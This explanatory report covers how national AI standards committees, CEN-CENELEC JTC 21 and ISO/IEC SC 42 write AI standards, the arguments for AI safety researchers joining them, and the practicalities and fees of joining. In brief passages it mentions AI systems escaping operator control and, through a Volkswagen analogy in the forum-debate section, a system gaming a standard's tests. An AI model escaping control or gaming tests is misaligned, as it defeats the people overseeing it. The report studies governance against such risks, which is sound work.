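# AI safety researchers on national standards committees as a way to reduce frontier risk

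## What is a national standards committee, and how does its text reach AI developers?

A national standards committee is a group that a country's standards organisation sets up to work on standards for one field. Its members are mostly volunteers from companies, universities, government and civil society. In artificial intelligence, these committees decide their country's position and vote on European and international draft standards, and choose experts to help write them. Some people who worry about frontier risk want AI safety researchers to join these committees. Frontier risk means severe harm to public safety or security from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models and systems of the day. Such harm could come, for instance, from a model that helps someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, or from a system that its operators can no longer control. Whether joining a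 committee helps reduce this risk depends on what the committee may decide and what happens to its text afterwards.

A standard is a published document with agreed requirements, methods or terms for a product or an activity. Following one is voluntary unless a law refers to it, a customer writes it into a contract, or an auditor checks a company against it. Standards have an unusually formal link to law in the EU. The EU's 2024 AI Act sets out what providers of high-risk systems must achieve and leaves most of the technical detail to standards. "High-risk" is a legal category that covers AI in areas such as hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and it does not mean the same thing as "frontier".

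The standards that matter most for the Act are harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities and courts presume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since an authority that disagrees has to disprove conformity. A provider may instead rely on its own reading of the law, but without that protection. In *Generative AI and international standardization* (2025), written while he chaired the European AI committee, Hallensleben calls harmonised standards "effectively a preferred path to compliance".

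### Three levels of committee

The national standards body is the lowest level. It represents a country in international and European standardization, as BSI does for the UK and AFNOR for France. For AI, it runs a mirror committee, so called because it follows the work of a committee abroad. One mirror committee can follow both the European and the international AI committees. The UK committee is responsible for mirroring both and for producing a national portfolio, according to BSI's *ART/1* page. Luxembourg's committee offers its members access to both, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from ILNAS, the country's standards body.

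The European committee, JTC 21, was set up in June 2021 by two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, and now writes the standards for the AI Act. The international committee, SC 42, has worked under the global organisations ISO and IEC since 2018. Formal agreements link the European and international tiers, and JTC 21 tries to reuse SC 42's work where it can, to save time and keep the two sets of standards from diverging.

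| Level | Who votes | Who comments | Who drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| National mirror committee | Its members settle the country's position | Its members; the public too, once a draft reaches public enquiry | Usually nobody; it nominates experts to the levels above |
| JTC 21 (Europe) | National standards bodies, with weighted votes | National bodies, European stakeholder organisations, Commission officials | Experts in working groups, most of them nominees of national bodies |
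| SC 42 (international) | National bodies that hold participating membership | National bodies | Experts in working groups, most of them nominees of national bodies |

The stakeholder organisations in the middle row can take part in JTC 21 without going through a country. EU law recognises four of them, which represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and trade unions. The small-business organisation chairs the working group that drafts the standards on risk management and quality management.

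Sources give different counts of the experts involved. Hallensleben, writing in late 2024, reported more than 140 experts in JTC 21 and an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 in about 24 national mirror committees. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, lists 300-plus experts from over 20 countries in JTC 21, and 48 participating members in SC 42. Neither source makes clear whether its JTC 21 figure covers everyone registered or only those who attend. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reported that over 250 experts from more than 35 national bodies attended SC 42's plenary in Singapore in April 2026.

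Hallensleben's estimate works out to roughly 40 to 80 people per mirror committee. BSI's page lists 110 items in progress for the UK committee. Most members presumably cannot read most drafts closely, so a newcomer who picks one text and knows it well could make a useful contribution.

### One clause on the European route

Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023) divide the European route into six steps in their overview of AI Act standards, last updated in July 2025. EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI has to run, was the first AI standard to complete all six. The example below uses an invented clause in that standard, which requires someone who did not build the AI system to review the test results before release and sign a record of the decision. The dates are those of the real standard.

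The Commission first drafts a standardisation request, with a list of topics and a delivery date. It consults the standards organisations and other interested parties, representatives of EU governments approve the request, and CEN and CENELEC accept or refuse it. The Commission issued its AI request in 2023 and replaced it in 2025, once the Act had its final wording. The topics fall into ten areas, including risk management, logging, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. The review clause would fit under quality management. An individual expert has little influence at this step beyond answering a consultation, yet the request limits the later work because JTC 21 has focused on the listed topics.

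A working group of nominated experts then drafts the standard, going through it line by line. One person can influence the standard most at this stage. An expert can propose the sentence about independent review, argue for "shall" over "should", and stay until the wording is settled. The project editor, the expert who keeps the draft text and works the agreed comments into it, probably has more influence over the exact wording than anyone else present. CEN and CENELEC don't pay any of these experts for their time. Commission officials attend to explain the law and spot problems early, but they don't vote or draft.

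A working group normally prefers to build on an international text. One existed for quality management, the AI management system standard ISO/IEC 42001, but the European Commission judged it unsuitable. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission explained that ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act differ fundamentally on what "risk" means and what the management system is for. Europe therefore needed its own text, which left the working group's experts with more to write.

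The convenor, who chairs the working group, judges whether the draft has enough agreement to move on, according to ITS Standards' *How we work*, a guide to the CEN process. But researchers can lose the chance to shape a draft before then. In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would receive those drafts only "for information and final comments", according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A researcher who joined that autumn would have been too late to write much of those six drafts.

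The complete draft then goes to enquiry, where national bodies comment and vote on the whole text. CEN and CENELEC planned to open the enquiry on EN 18286 within weeks of that October decision. According to CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* guidance, a national body can only vote to approve, disapprove or abstain, so it uses comments to request specific changes. A researcher outside the working group can still persuade the mirror committee to submit a comment proposing a tighter review clause, and to vote accordingly. Members of the public can also comment but can't vote.

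The comments go back to the working group, and they often conflict. One country may want the reviewer to come from outside the company while another wants no reviewer at all. The experts can look for a compromise, or reject a comment and risk a "no" vote from that country later. As Pouget and colleagues point out, they can also drop the disputed passage, even if the standard then no longer covers everything the Commission asked for. The group could remove the review clause this way without any country voting on it separately. If the response is very hostile, the group may have to rewrite large parts of the draft and hold a second enquiry.

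In the formal vote, national bodies cast weighted votes on the final draft. CEN permits no technical changes between this vote and publication, so a committee member can no longer improve the clause but can argue for a national "no", which can send the text back for another round. The AI standards may never reach this stage, because the October 2025 measures allow JTC 21 to skip the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive. JTC 21 then leaves comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard. CENELEC's *Voting Policy* (2024) advises committees against skipping the vote while the enquiry result is still pending. If JTC 21 does skip it, a clause has to be in the draft before the enquiry opens to appear in the first edition.

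CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). Once a European standard is published, every CEN member country must adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. Small Business Standards' *How are standards drafted* adds that the standard is reviewed within five years, so an expert whose clause failed the first time can propose it again.

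A published standard has legal effect under the AI Act only if the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, after assessing whether the text matches the request and the law. The Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, with effect from 14 October 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm note, explains that providers that apply the standard are now presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. The duties themselves start to apply in December 2027. Experts have no formal part in the Commission's assessment or its decision to cite, and after citation only EU member states and the European Parliament can formally object.

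Some of this may change, because the Commission has proposed new rules that would set clearer deadlines, allow the use of interim drafts to support conformity, and give other standards organisations a role where the need is urgent or highly specialised. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that Parliament and the Council, where member governments sit, must both examine the proposal before it can take effect.

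### The international route

The Commission plays no part at the start or end of SC 42's procedure. A committee may first explore a topic as a preliminary work item before it commits to a standard. National bodies then vote on a new work item proposal. If they accept it, a working group writes working drafts, and the committee circulates a committee draft for national comments. National bodies then vote and comment on a draft international standard, and in some cases vote once more on a final draft before publication. Technical specifications and technical reports, which carry less weight than full standards, follow a shorter procedure.

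A researcher has more influence over how work starts here than in the European route. Hallensleben notes that standards work usually begins when experts propose an item through their national committee, once enough organisations, usually companies, see value in it. Singapore, for example, proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI through benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and SC 42 considered it at the April 2026 plenary. Proposals can also stall. BSI's page shows one on AI system logging that dates from April 2023 and is still at the proposal stage.

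An SC 42 standard reaches developers through contracts, through certification, or through a European standard if JTC 21 adopts or borrows its text. On its own, an SC 42 standard gives no presumption of conformity.

### Consensus, loyalty and confidentiality

Both routes require consensus, which CEN defines as general agreement with no "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned, after an effort to reconcile conflicting arguments. Unanimity, which CEN defines as the absence of negative votes, is stricter. Hallensleben says that consensus has no exact threshold, but that the accepted level is near unanimity. An expert who keeps objecting with reasons can therefore hold up a clause, though a convenor can set aside a lone objection that does not come from an "important part" of the interests concerned. Every other expert has the same power,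 so a few opponents can block a demanding clause.

Experts nominated at national level are not delegates who must follow instructions. Pouget and colleagues report that the European code of conduct obliges experts in working groups to "work for the net benefit of the European community", even where that means setting aside the preferences of whoever pays their salary, travel and fees. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), addressed to a civil society group that campaigns on lobbying, describes the code as mandatory for all participants and says that each meeting starts with a reminder of it. It is unclear how far the rule changes behaviour. Hallensleben concedes that full-time standards experts, often from large companies, know the procedures better and find it easier to advance their employer's agenda. The duty also applies to a researcher employed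 by a safety charity, who has to argue for a clause on the ground that it benefits Europe as a whole.

Researchers will probably find the confidentiality rules the hardest to get used to. Experts may not reveal the content of working drafts or ongoing discussions, so a researcher cannot post a draft clause on a forum and ask colleagues to find flaws in it. The code also forbids experts to disclose who else took part, or whom those people work for, without consent. The official online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes about JTC 21's work, refers readers who want details of a draft to their national standards body. The wider public first sees a draft at the enquiry stage.

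Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about this secrecy, arguing that the public has an overriding interest in knowing who drafts rules with legal effect. The Commission answered that drafts, minutes and agendas are not part of EU law, because a standard has no legal effect before citation, and that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This argument is legally coherent, but it means that outsiders learn how a clause came about, if at all, only after they can no longer affect it. In November 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

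### Process requirements and outcome requirements

A clause's type also affects what it can achieve. An outcome requirement sets a result or limit that the system must meet, while a process requirement specifies what an organisation must do, such as assess risks, without fixing the result. Pouget and colleagues illustrate outcome requirements with lead in food. Experts decide that the risk from a given food is acceptable if its lead content is below a certain number of parts per million, and a laboratory tests a representative sample against that limit. A shopkeeper who knows no toxicology can then rely on the test result.

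Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management, is less definite. It requires providers to take measures until the residual risk (the risk that remains) is "judged to be acceptable", and Article 8 requires that judgement to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. A standard could specify to whom the risk must be acceptable, which specialists should decide, how to estimate the remaining risk, when to consult the people affected, and which hazards to check for, but none of these is a numerical limit. Pouget and colleagues think the experts are unlikely to find numerical limits for high-risk AI, because the field is too varied and lacks decades of experience with stable products.

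An auditor can measure the lead in food, but auditing residual risk means reading records and checking whether the right people took the right steps. A provider could take every step and still release a dangerous system because its specialists judged badly. The imagined clause about independent review is also a process requirement. It would make a bad test result harder to hide, but it doesn't define which results are bad.

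The Commission assesses harmonised standards against a checklist that somewhat favours requirements about outcomes. Under the checklist, wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests should be reproducible, and requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company. A quality management standard can hardly meet that last criterion in full, because Article 17 is about how a provider organises its work. Standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity have more room for measurable requirements. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements. An expert who wants a measurable limit for accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity can therefore tell the working group that a vague clause may fail the Commission's assessment.

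## Why do some people want AI safety researchers on these committees?

The case for sending safety researchers into this process predates the AI Act. In *Standards for AI Governance*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cihon (2019) urged AI researchers to get involved while SC 42's projects were still few and preliminary. He expected the work to become more political over time, as it had for mobile phone standards.

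### Cihon's 2019 case

Cihon worried mainly that countries competing for AI companies might regulate them lightly, and that companies racing each other might neglect safety. He thought international standards bodies could help sooner than a new institution because they already had experts, worldwide reach and a method for building consensus.

The first argument is that standards could help rivals coordinate. Developers can't easily see how carefully their competitors work, and publishing everything could spread dangerous capabilities. A developer that publicly commits to a particular standard reveals something about its practices without revealing its research. Standards also give countries shared definitions and measurements on which they can build later agreements. Cihon compares this to the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, a framework that led to the Montreal Protocol. The comparison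 is loose, because governments negotiated the Vienna Convention as a treaty and could bind themselves to it.

Cihon also claimed that standards spread good practice. In 2017, companies in 159 countries held nearly 40,000 certificates for ISO 27001, on information security. ISO 14001, on environmental management, had over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, even though certification could cost more than $100,000 per facility. He conceded that ISO 14001 had not solved the larger environmental problems. These figures are good evidence that a costly voluntary standard can spread, but because they don't measure harm avoided, they are weak evidence that an AI standard would make anyone safer.

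The third claim is that standards make later regulation easier. In a July 2019 article for the United Nations University, Cihon called them a "first step" and noted that treaties, government policies and procurement contracts had drawn on standards before.

Cihon also explains why some standards need outside pressure. Phone makers willingly adopt a common standard because they gain when all phones can call each other, but a polluter gains by ignoring a pollution standard unless somebody checks. A safety standard for AI research resembles the pollution case, because the developer pays for the precautions while other people get much of the benefit. Cihon concludes that nobody is likely to produce such a standard without a concerted effort from the AI community.

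He sketched two standards he would like to see. One would require researchers to fill in a checklist before starting a project, recording a precise specification of the system, the measures taken to make it robust and the methods for checking it. Later versions could add outside certification and even real-time monitoring of large computing runs. The other would set a common way to measure what AI systems can do, which safety rules or an international agreement could refer to.

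### From joining committees to supplying text

O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung renewed the call in a forum essay, "How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety" (TAI is transformative AI, roughly AI powerful enough to reshape society). They wrote it while NIST, the US standards agency, was still drafting its AI Risk Management Framework. They proposed first finding the technical measures that make catastrophic failures less likely, then making sure that frontier developers adopt them, for instance by law.

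O'Keefe and colleagues describe how safety practices can become regulation in the US. Safety experts in industry first settle on good practices informally. Private standards organisations turn some of these into standards, which lawmakers may later write into regulation. O'Keefe and colleagues list faults in this process, including industry capture, slow procedures, weak democratic accountability and standards that cost hundreds of dollars to read, and they don't claim it is the best way to regulate technology. But they argue that lawmakers will use it anyway, and that good safety practices may not be adopted if nobody has prepared them in time.

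Supporters also think standards could help even if no law requires developers to follow them, by giving outsiders a minimum to judge developers against and making good practices easier to copy. US law also gives standards work special antitrust protection, so competing developers can cooperate on safety in that work with less legal risk.

The essay supports working through existing committees less strongly than Cihon's report does. It recommends joining them partly to learn how they work, and raises the question of whether a new organisation devoted to transformative AI would do better. In a comment on the essay, Cihon agreed that a dedicated body "could well make sense". He also advised prioritising CEN and CENELEC, because their standards would support the AI Act and companies might use them outside Europe too.

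The AI Standards Lab set out to write text for standards committees. In *Open positions*, Holtman (2023) advertised for research analysts to write contributions to AI risk management standards, including for catastrophic risks, with the immediate aim of speeding up work in JTC 21. The analysts would review safety research and rewrite it in the style of a standard, as checklists of risk sources, harms and countermeasures. The Lab's approach assumes that committees lack usable text as much as people. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on risks from advanced AI, recommended a $200,000 grant for this work.

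### Five premises

These authors don't set out their argument formally, but it seems to need five premises:

1. Committees will write AI standards whether or not safety researchers take part.
2. Regulators and auditors will rely on those standards.
3. Few people on the committees work on severe risks, so one more makes a difference.
4. Committees accept good text on its merits.
5. Safety research has practices mature enough to standardize.

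**Committees will write AI standards whether or not safety researchers take part.** This was already very likely in 2019, when the US and China had both made international AI standards a priority. Cihon reasoned that once one large country tries to shape a standard, others have to do the same or risk harming their own companies. Brookings' *Small Yards, Big Tents* (2024) found that the US, China and the EU all treat standards as critical to their AI strategies. One AI standard, EN 18286, has now been published.

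But the premise is true of AI standards in general, not of the ones that safety researchers most want, such as the research safety standard that Cihon sketched. A researcher can join a project that will go ahead regardless and try to improve it, or try to start one that nobody else has asked for. The premise supports only the first option, since the second requires persuading national bodies that the work is worth doing.

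**Regulators and auditors will rely on the result.** This premise is fairly secure for the parts of the AI Act that harmonised standards cover, because systems that meet those standards get a presumption of conformity. But the European Commission describes this as a benefit for providers of high-risk systems, and frontier models don't automatically count as high-risk.

Outside Europe, standards can gain force through World Trade Organization rules, which Cihon says require members to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. He also says that the rules cover products and related processes but not fundamental AI research, and that a country may depart from a standard to deal with urgent safety or security problems. Governments and large companies can also require a standard in their contracts, and a company that follows one may get cheaper insurance or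 some protection in court. O'Keefe and colleagues add that the US Federal Trade Commission has repeatedly implied that following independent standards may help a company show that it obeys the law.

Legal scholars Mueller and Yoo (2026) argue in *Taking Standards Seriously* that private standards are the most promising "second-best" way to govern AI, because practical constraints make the ideal unachievable. Their argument supports using standards in general, but it does not settle whether any particular standard would deal with severe risks.

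**One more safety researcher makes a difference.** The evidence that few committee members work on severe risks is weak. O'Keefe and colleagues only "suspect" that concerns about these risks are underrepresented, and they give no count. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) reports that AI standards work has concentrated on market efficiency and ethics, but it cites Cihon's 2019 report for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. The AI Standards Hub, a UK initiative, listed "cross-fertilisation between the AI safety and AI standards communities" as a topic at one of its events, which weakly suggests that the two groups didn't already overlap much.

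The value of adding one more person also depends on how much a single expert can do, and Cihon thought it was a lot. An expert in a standards body helps write the rule and can keep doing research at the same time, whereas one who testifies to a parliament or sits on a UN expert group gives advice that others may ignore. More than 100 delegates came to JTC 21's meeting in Stavanger in May 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI and Standards*, but smaller working groups do the drafting, so the size of the meetings doesn't refute Cihon's view.

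One of Cihon's examples suggests that a lone researcher may still be outnumbered. When Microsoft wanted ISO to adopt its Open XML document format, it placed its experts on several national committees, which then influenced the discussion at ISO. A safety charity with one person in one country can't do that. The researcher's advantage is more likely to be knowledge of a subject that the other people drafting a clause don't know.

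Cihon says that anyone who wants to change an international standard generally has to give technical reasons. This helps AI safety researchers, who are used to arguing this way. But he warns in a footnote that technical reasoning can support several versions of the same standard, each favouring different people. Sound reasoning therefore gets a proposal discussed, but committee members may still choose between technically defensible proposals based on whose interests they serve.

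Other experts are more worried. In *More Skeptical About Standards (and value-aligned design and AI non-exceptionalism)*, Bryson (2023) fears that companies use standards too much for regulatory capture, which means bending rules to suit the industry they are meant to restrain. Her view carries some weight because she earlier co-wrote a much-cited article on standards for ethical AI design. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports similar criticism from Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy. They argue that the process for setting the AI Act's standards lacks adequate public scrutiny, accountability and chances to participate.

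Yeung and Shaw are mainly concerned with fundamental rights, and they say in the same article that European standardization works well for making products compatible and setting minimum levels of health and safety protection. Frontier risk is a safety problem, so their warning may apply to it less strongly. However, experts can settle many disputes over conventional products by testing, as with lead in food. Without a reliable test, a committee has less to base its decision on besides the interests and reputations of the people arguing.

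The weakest premise seems to be that safety research has practices ready to standardize. Cihon called the field young in 2019, and wrote that a standard for measuring capabilities could not come before the fundamental research. O'Keefe and colleagues were more hopeful. They saw companies, academics and civil society groups converging on some fairly concrete measures, though they thought standardization would suit "by no means all" of them. Cihon liked their list of candidates but asked whether safety experts supported it. He proposed regularly surveying experts on how mature each practice was and which should come first.

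The doubts apply especially to general-purpose models. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, expected the gap in AI standards for both risk assessment and mitigation to be hard to fill, and treated models like GPT-4 as a separate challenge. In another comment on the essay, Krier supported the idea overall but noted that good standards first need a lot of work on measurement and assessment.

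Still, a committee can use a practice that doesn't solve the whole problem. Researchers can agree that a developer should record how it tested a model, with which tools and for how long, well before they agree on what result would make the model safe. The Lab's checklists require similarly modest agreement. So the premise seems reasonable for process requirements about testing, documentation and known hazards, but much more doubtful for outcome requirements that would stop a dangerous release. Holtman has argued, though, that if experts can't agree on how to verify a system's safety, they can simply leave it with no way to comply.

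### When developers take their seats

Cihon complained in 2019 that leading AI organisations were "conspicuously absent" from standards work, and the Future of Humanity Institute repeated the point in its summary of his report. This was only partly true even then, since the report also notes that Google and Microsoft belonged to the US committee that mirrors SC 42. None of the leading AI organisations belonged to the British mirror committee.

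This is less true now. By June 2026, OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* listed SC 42 among the bodies the company takes part in. OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check. The company doesn't say how many people it sends to SC 42, which drafts they work on or what they argue for, and it doesn't mention JTC 21. Its participation also doesn't show that every frontier developer takes part.

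This is partly what Cihon argued for, since his first recommendation was that leading developers should learn how standards work and get involved. They bring expertise that outsiders often lack. For example, OpenAI says that a report on a frontier evaluation should disclose the exact system tested, its access to tools, the methods used to draw out its capabilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. People who have run such tests know which of these details change the outcome. Developers' involvement also makes adoption more likely, because a company that helped write a clause will find it harder to justify ignoring it.

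But developers also have an interest in standards that match what they already do. Cihon argues that when a national standard becomes international, that country's companies benefit because their products already fit it. The same logic applies to a developer's safety policy. OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and says it wants to turn lessons from frontier development into shared practices. A standard modelled on that framework could improve practices at weaker companies while requiring little change at OpenAI. The consensus rule also helps a developer delay a clause that would burden it.

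The case for an independent researcher therefore changes. In 2019, the researcher could hope to bring knowledge of advanced AI that the committee lacked. Once developers have brought that knowledge, the researcher may be more useful checking whether a proposed clause would ever require anyone to delay a release, and offering stricter wording if it wouldn't. This is harder, because the opponents now know the technology at least as well as the researcher does. But developers also employ safety researchers, and one of them might argue for a strict clause that the company's product teams dislike.

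### Objections from the forum debate

One commenter on the essay by O'Keefe and colleagues doubted that standards could regulate transformative AI at all. The commenter argued that a developer that wants to be safe will have to go beyond any standard, so complying with one would only distract it. Worse, the commenter said, standards could slow down the most responsible developers and let a reckless one build transformative AI first.

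A second commenter, who disclosed working in the field, replied that browsers and websites from different companies work together because standards bodies agreed on common rules such as HTTP. This commenter worried less about defection because they expected the leading developers to have plenty of resources, attract public scrutiny and want to be seen taking part. That is plausible for well-known companies that sell to the public. But a developer that doesn't care about its reputation might still defect, and only legal enforcement could do much to stop it.

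The sceptic then challenged the analogy because web protocols had many security flaws, and engineers improved them by making mistakes and patching them afterwards. This objection is serious for frontier risk, because some failures might leave no chance to patch them. Cihon's contrast between phones and pollution also applies here, since companies gain customers from web standards but mostly face costs from safety standards.

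The second commenter replied that security is never perfect, that formal guarantees of safety are probably impossible, and that it makes sense to use whatever coordination methods have worked before. They suggested encryption as a better comparison. Several large messaging services use the same well-tested protocol, and when someone finds a weakness, the many adopters help to fix it quickly. The sceptic accepted that standards can help with security but still expected them to distract from alignment, the work of making an AI's goals match human intentions. Encryption is closer to the problem than web browsing, but cryptographers can attack a protocol for years before most people depend on it, while developers replace frontier models quickly.

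A third commenter took a middle position, which seems easier to defend because it doesn't assume the committee knows how to build a safe system. Standards probably won't specify how to solve alignment, but they could steer research towards useful topics, limit how quickly an AI agent could escape control (for instance through rules on internet access), and give countries a shared basis for monitoring.

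Cihon raised a different difficulty in his own comment. Standards usually spread good practice from the leading companies to everyone else, so they raise the minimum but have trouble influencing the leaders, where frontier risk largely comes from. He thought this was "not insurmountable" but admitted that using standards for alignment would depart from their normal role. He suggested a separate body drawn from people concerned about alignment. Such a body might agree on stricter rules sooner, but it would need some other way to get sceptical companies and governments to adopt them.

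Krier asked what the Volkswagen emissions scandal would look like for transformative AI. Volkswagen had programmed its cars to recognise an official test and pollute less while it ran. A developer might likewise meet the letter of a standard while its system remained dangerous. The essay's partial answer is that an ideal standards organisation would also place duties on the company as a whole. The company would have to look for safety problems in good faith, and could not conclude that a system is safe merely because it meets every listed requirement. An auditor would still have to judge what counts as good faith.

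Krier also warned that geopolitics would complicate the work. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research centre, describes the major powers as trying to export their values through the technical standards they promote, with American and European initiatives fairly well aligned and Chinese ones diverging from both. This is in tension with Cihon's hope that standards would build trust between rivals. In his 2019 report, Cihon already expected countries to fight over who gains most from a standard, but he thought they would still do better with a common one than with separate national rules. This argument is convincing for standards that open up markets, but less so for safety measures, because a country may think it gains more by letting its own developers move faster.

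Cihon had also anticipated the worry that standards might increase risk. Common standards make AI cheaper to deploy across borders, which brings in money and could speed up the race to develop it. He answered that standards bodies will produce those efficiency gains with or without safety researchers, and that researchers who take part can at least push for safety practices as well. His argument depends on how much they achieve. If they fail to get safety clauses into a standard, their names may still lend it more credibility than it deserves.

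## How does a researcher join, and what does it cost?

A researcher normally joins through a national committee, because neither SC 42 nor JTC 21 takes applications from individuals. The steps are to choose a draft, find the national committee that follows it, check who may join, apply, attend its meetings, and then ask for a nomination to the working group. Choosing the draft comes first because joining takes time, and some drafts will be nearly finished by the time the researcher gets in.

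### From a draft to a working group

BSI's list for ART/1, the UK's AI committee, gives the stage of each item, so a newcomer can quickly rule out those that are too far along. In June 2026, a technical specification on addressing risks in generative AI had just entered drafting, so an expert who joined then could still propose whole clauses. A specification on verifying and validating AI systems had already reached approval, which left little to influence. Drafting of another, on reliability assessment, was scheduled to start on 27 October 2026, so someone who applied in the summer could have joined before the work began.

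For European work, the researcher should also check whether the draft answers the Commission's request. *AI en standaarden* (2024), slides from the Dutch digital policy platform ECP, counted more than 30 items in JTC 21's programme and noted that some are not directly needed for the request. Those items are unlikely to lead to a presumption of conformity. American researchers can consider a draft on frontier AI itself. *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), from ANSI, which represents the US in ISO, is an open invitation to academia and civil society, as well as industry and government, to join that project.

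The right committee depends on the country where the researcher or their employer is based. The American committee, INCITS/Artificial Intelligence, mirrors only SC 42, unlike the UK one, according to INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* page. The US doesn't belong to CEN or CENELEC, so an American who wants to work on the AI Act's standards would probably need a European employer or stakeholder organisation to send them. Researchers can look up which American committee follows an ISO committee in ANSI's *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities* (2025), which gives a contact for each.

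To apply in the UK, a candidate fills in an online form, uploads a CV and names the standard or committee they want to work on. Under BSI's 2021 *Committee Recruitment Policy*, the committee manager then considers whether the candidate's knowledge would help and whether the committee already has enough people with it. The manager may ask current members for their views. BSI makes the final decision and aims to finish within four weeks. A safety researcher should therefore explain what they know that the committee lacks. Experience of testing models for dangerous capabilities is likely to count for more than a general concern about AI.

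New members start with national meetings. BSI's *Committee Member Role Description* estimates three or four a year when a committee has active work, with much of the other work done by email and on an online platform. Members who miss three meetings in a row without sending apologies or comments no longer count as engaged. The type of membership also matters, because observers and "papers only" members have no right to comment under BSI's *Standards-Makers Policy* (2023).

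The last step is nomination. In the UK, the mirror committee decides whom to send to a European working group, according to Water UK, a trade association whose representatives often go. BSI's *UK Expert Role Description* (2020) lists previous standards-making experience as essential, so even a researcher with an excellent publication record may first have to spend time on the national committee or one of its drafting panels. The rule may not be strict in practice, because BSI also says that some UK expert roles may be open to people who aren't committee members.

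The committee can also send someone abroad as a UK Delegate to present its view at one meeting. The next meeting may have an entirely different delegation. A UK Expert contributes their own knowledge to a working group, usually until the group finishes its task, and consults the UK committee where appropriate. The expert role is the better fit for a researcher who wants to write clauses.

### Terms in five countries

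In the UK, most committee members are backed by an organisation, such as an employer, a professional body or a university. BSI's *The benefits of getting involved in developing standards* says individuals may also join in their own right if they can show that the committee would benefit. A charity or research institute can become a nominating organisation, but the conditions might exclude a very new one. BSI's *Nominating Organization Role Description* asks for a formal constitution, open and non-discriminatory criteria for engagement, and "an authoritative voice" for a defined interest. BSI may still turn down the person an organisation nominates.

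The American committee mainly takes organisations. According to INCITS's *Membership Info*, each one signs an agreement, pays a yearly fee and may name one principal representative and any number of alternates. This suits a small institute, because several researchers can share the reading for a single fee. An undated INCITS list of participants includes the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on threats to humanity's survival, along with universities, Microsoft, Apple and the National Security Agency. A few entries look like surnames, which suggests that individuals can also join. Members may draft text or just follow the work, and INCITS says that all members are eligible to attend SC 42's international meetings.

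DIN, the German body, requires an organisation to authorise each expert. DIN's starter guide, *1 … 2 … 3 … dabei!*, explains that the expert should be able to make decisions for the organisation so that the committee's work doesn't stall. A doctoral student would need a supervisor or institute willing to give them that authority.

France also lets people take part through an association. France Digitale, which represents start-ups, is a permanent member of AFNOR's AI commission on behalf of its members, and one of its staff sits in a JTC 21 group on the interests of small companies. A French safety organisation could presumably represent several research groups in the same way. France's general rulebook, *Regles pour la normalisation* (2017), has separate rules for taking part in a national commission and for naming French participants to European and international groups, so a researcher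 who joins the commission isn't automatically nominated to those groups.

The Dutch standards body, NEN, has a committee on AI and big data with its own working groups. A researcher who wants to help draft standards needs to join this committee rather than NEN's looser "AI platform", which is easy to confuse with it. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reports that platform members meet twice a year, hear about new work and give advice when asked, but have no direct influence on international standards.

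| Body | Yearly fee | Relief for academics or charities |
|---|---|---|
| BSI (UK) | None listed for committee members | None needed |
| INCITS (US) | $2,275 for a technical committee in 2024 | No published terms for the AI committee |
| DIN (Germany) | €1,320 plus VAT from 2025, for up to two seats | Public research institutions are exempt; charities are not on the list |
| AFNOR (France) | Charges a fee, but its brochure gives no amount | Ask AFNOR |
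| NEN (Netherlands) | No readily public figure | Ask NEN |

The American price comes from an INCITS fee sheet and includes access to the matching international work. The German price comes from DIN's *FINA25* (2024), a summary of its new funding model. An expert who joins more groups pays more. DIN's *Angepasstes Finanzierungsmodell* (2024) gives an example in which the fee for a person who sits in three groups is €2,640.

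DIN exempts experts from the public sector and public research institutions, but its list doesn't mention private charities. A small charity can probably pay less by joining DIN. In 2025, DIN charged organisations with two to ten staff €400 for membership and gave them a rebate on one committee contribution worth €1,320. At those rates, joining DIN costs less than half as much as paying for the committee without membership. A charity may want to confirm this with DIN before applying.

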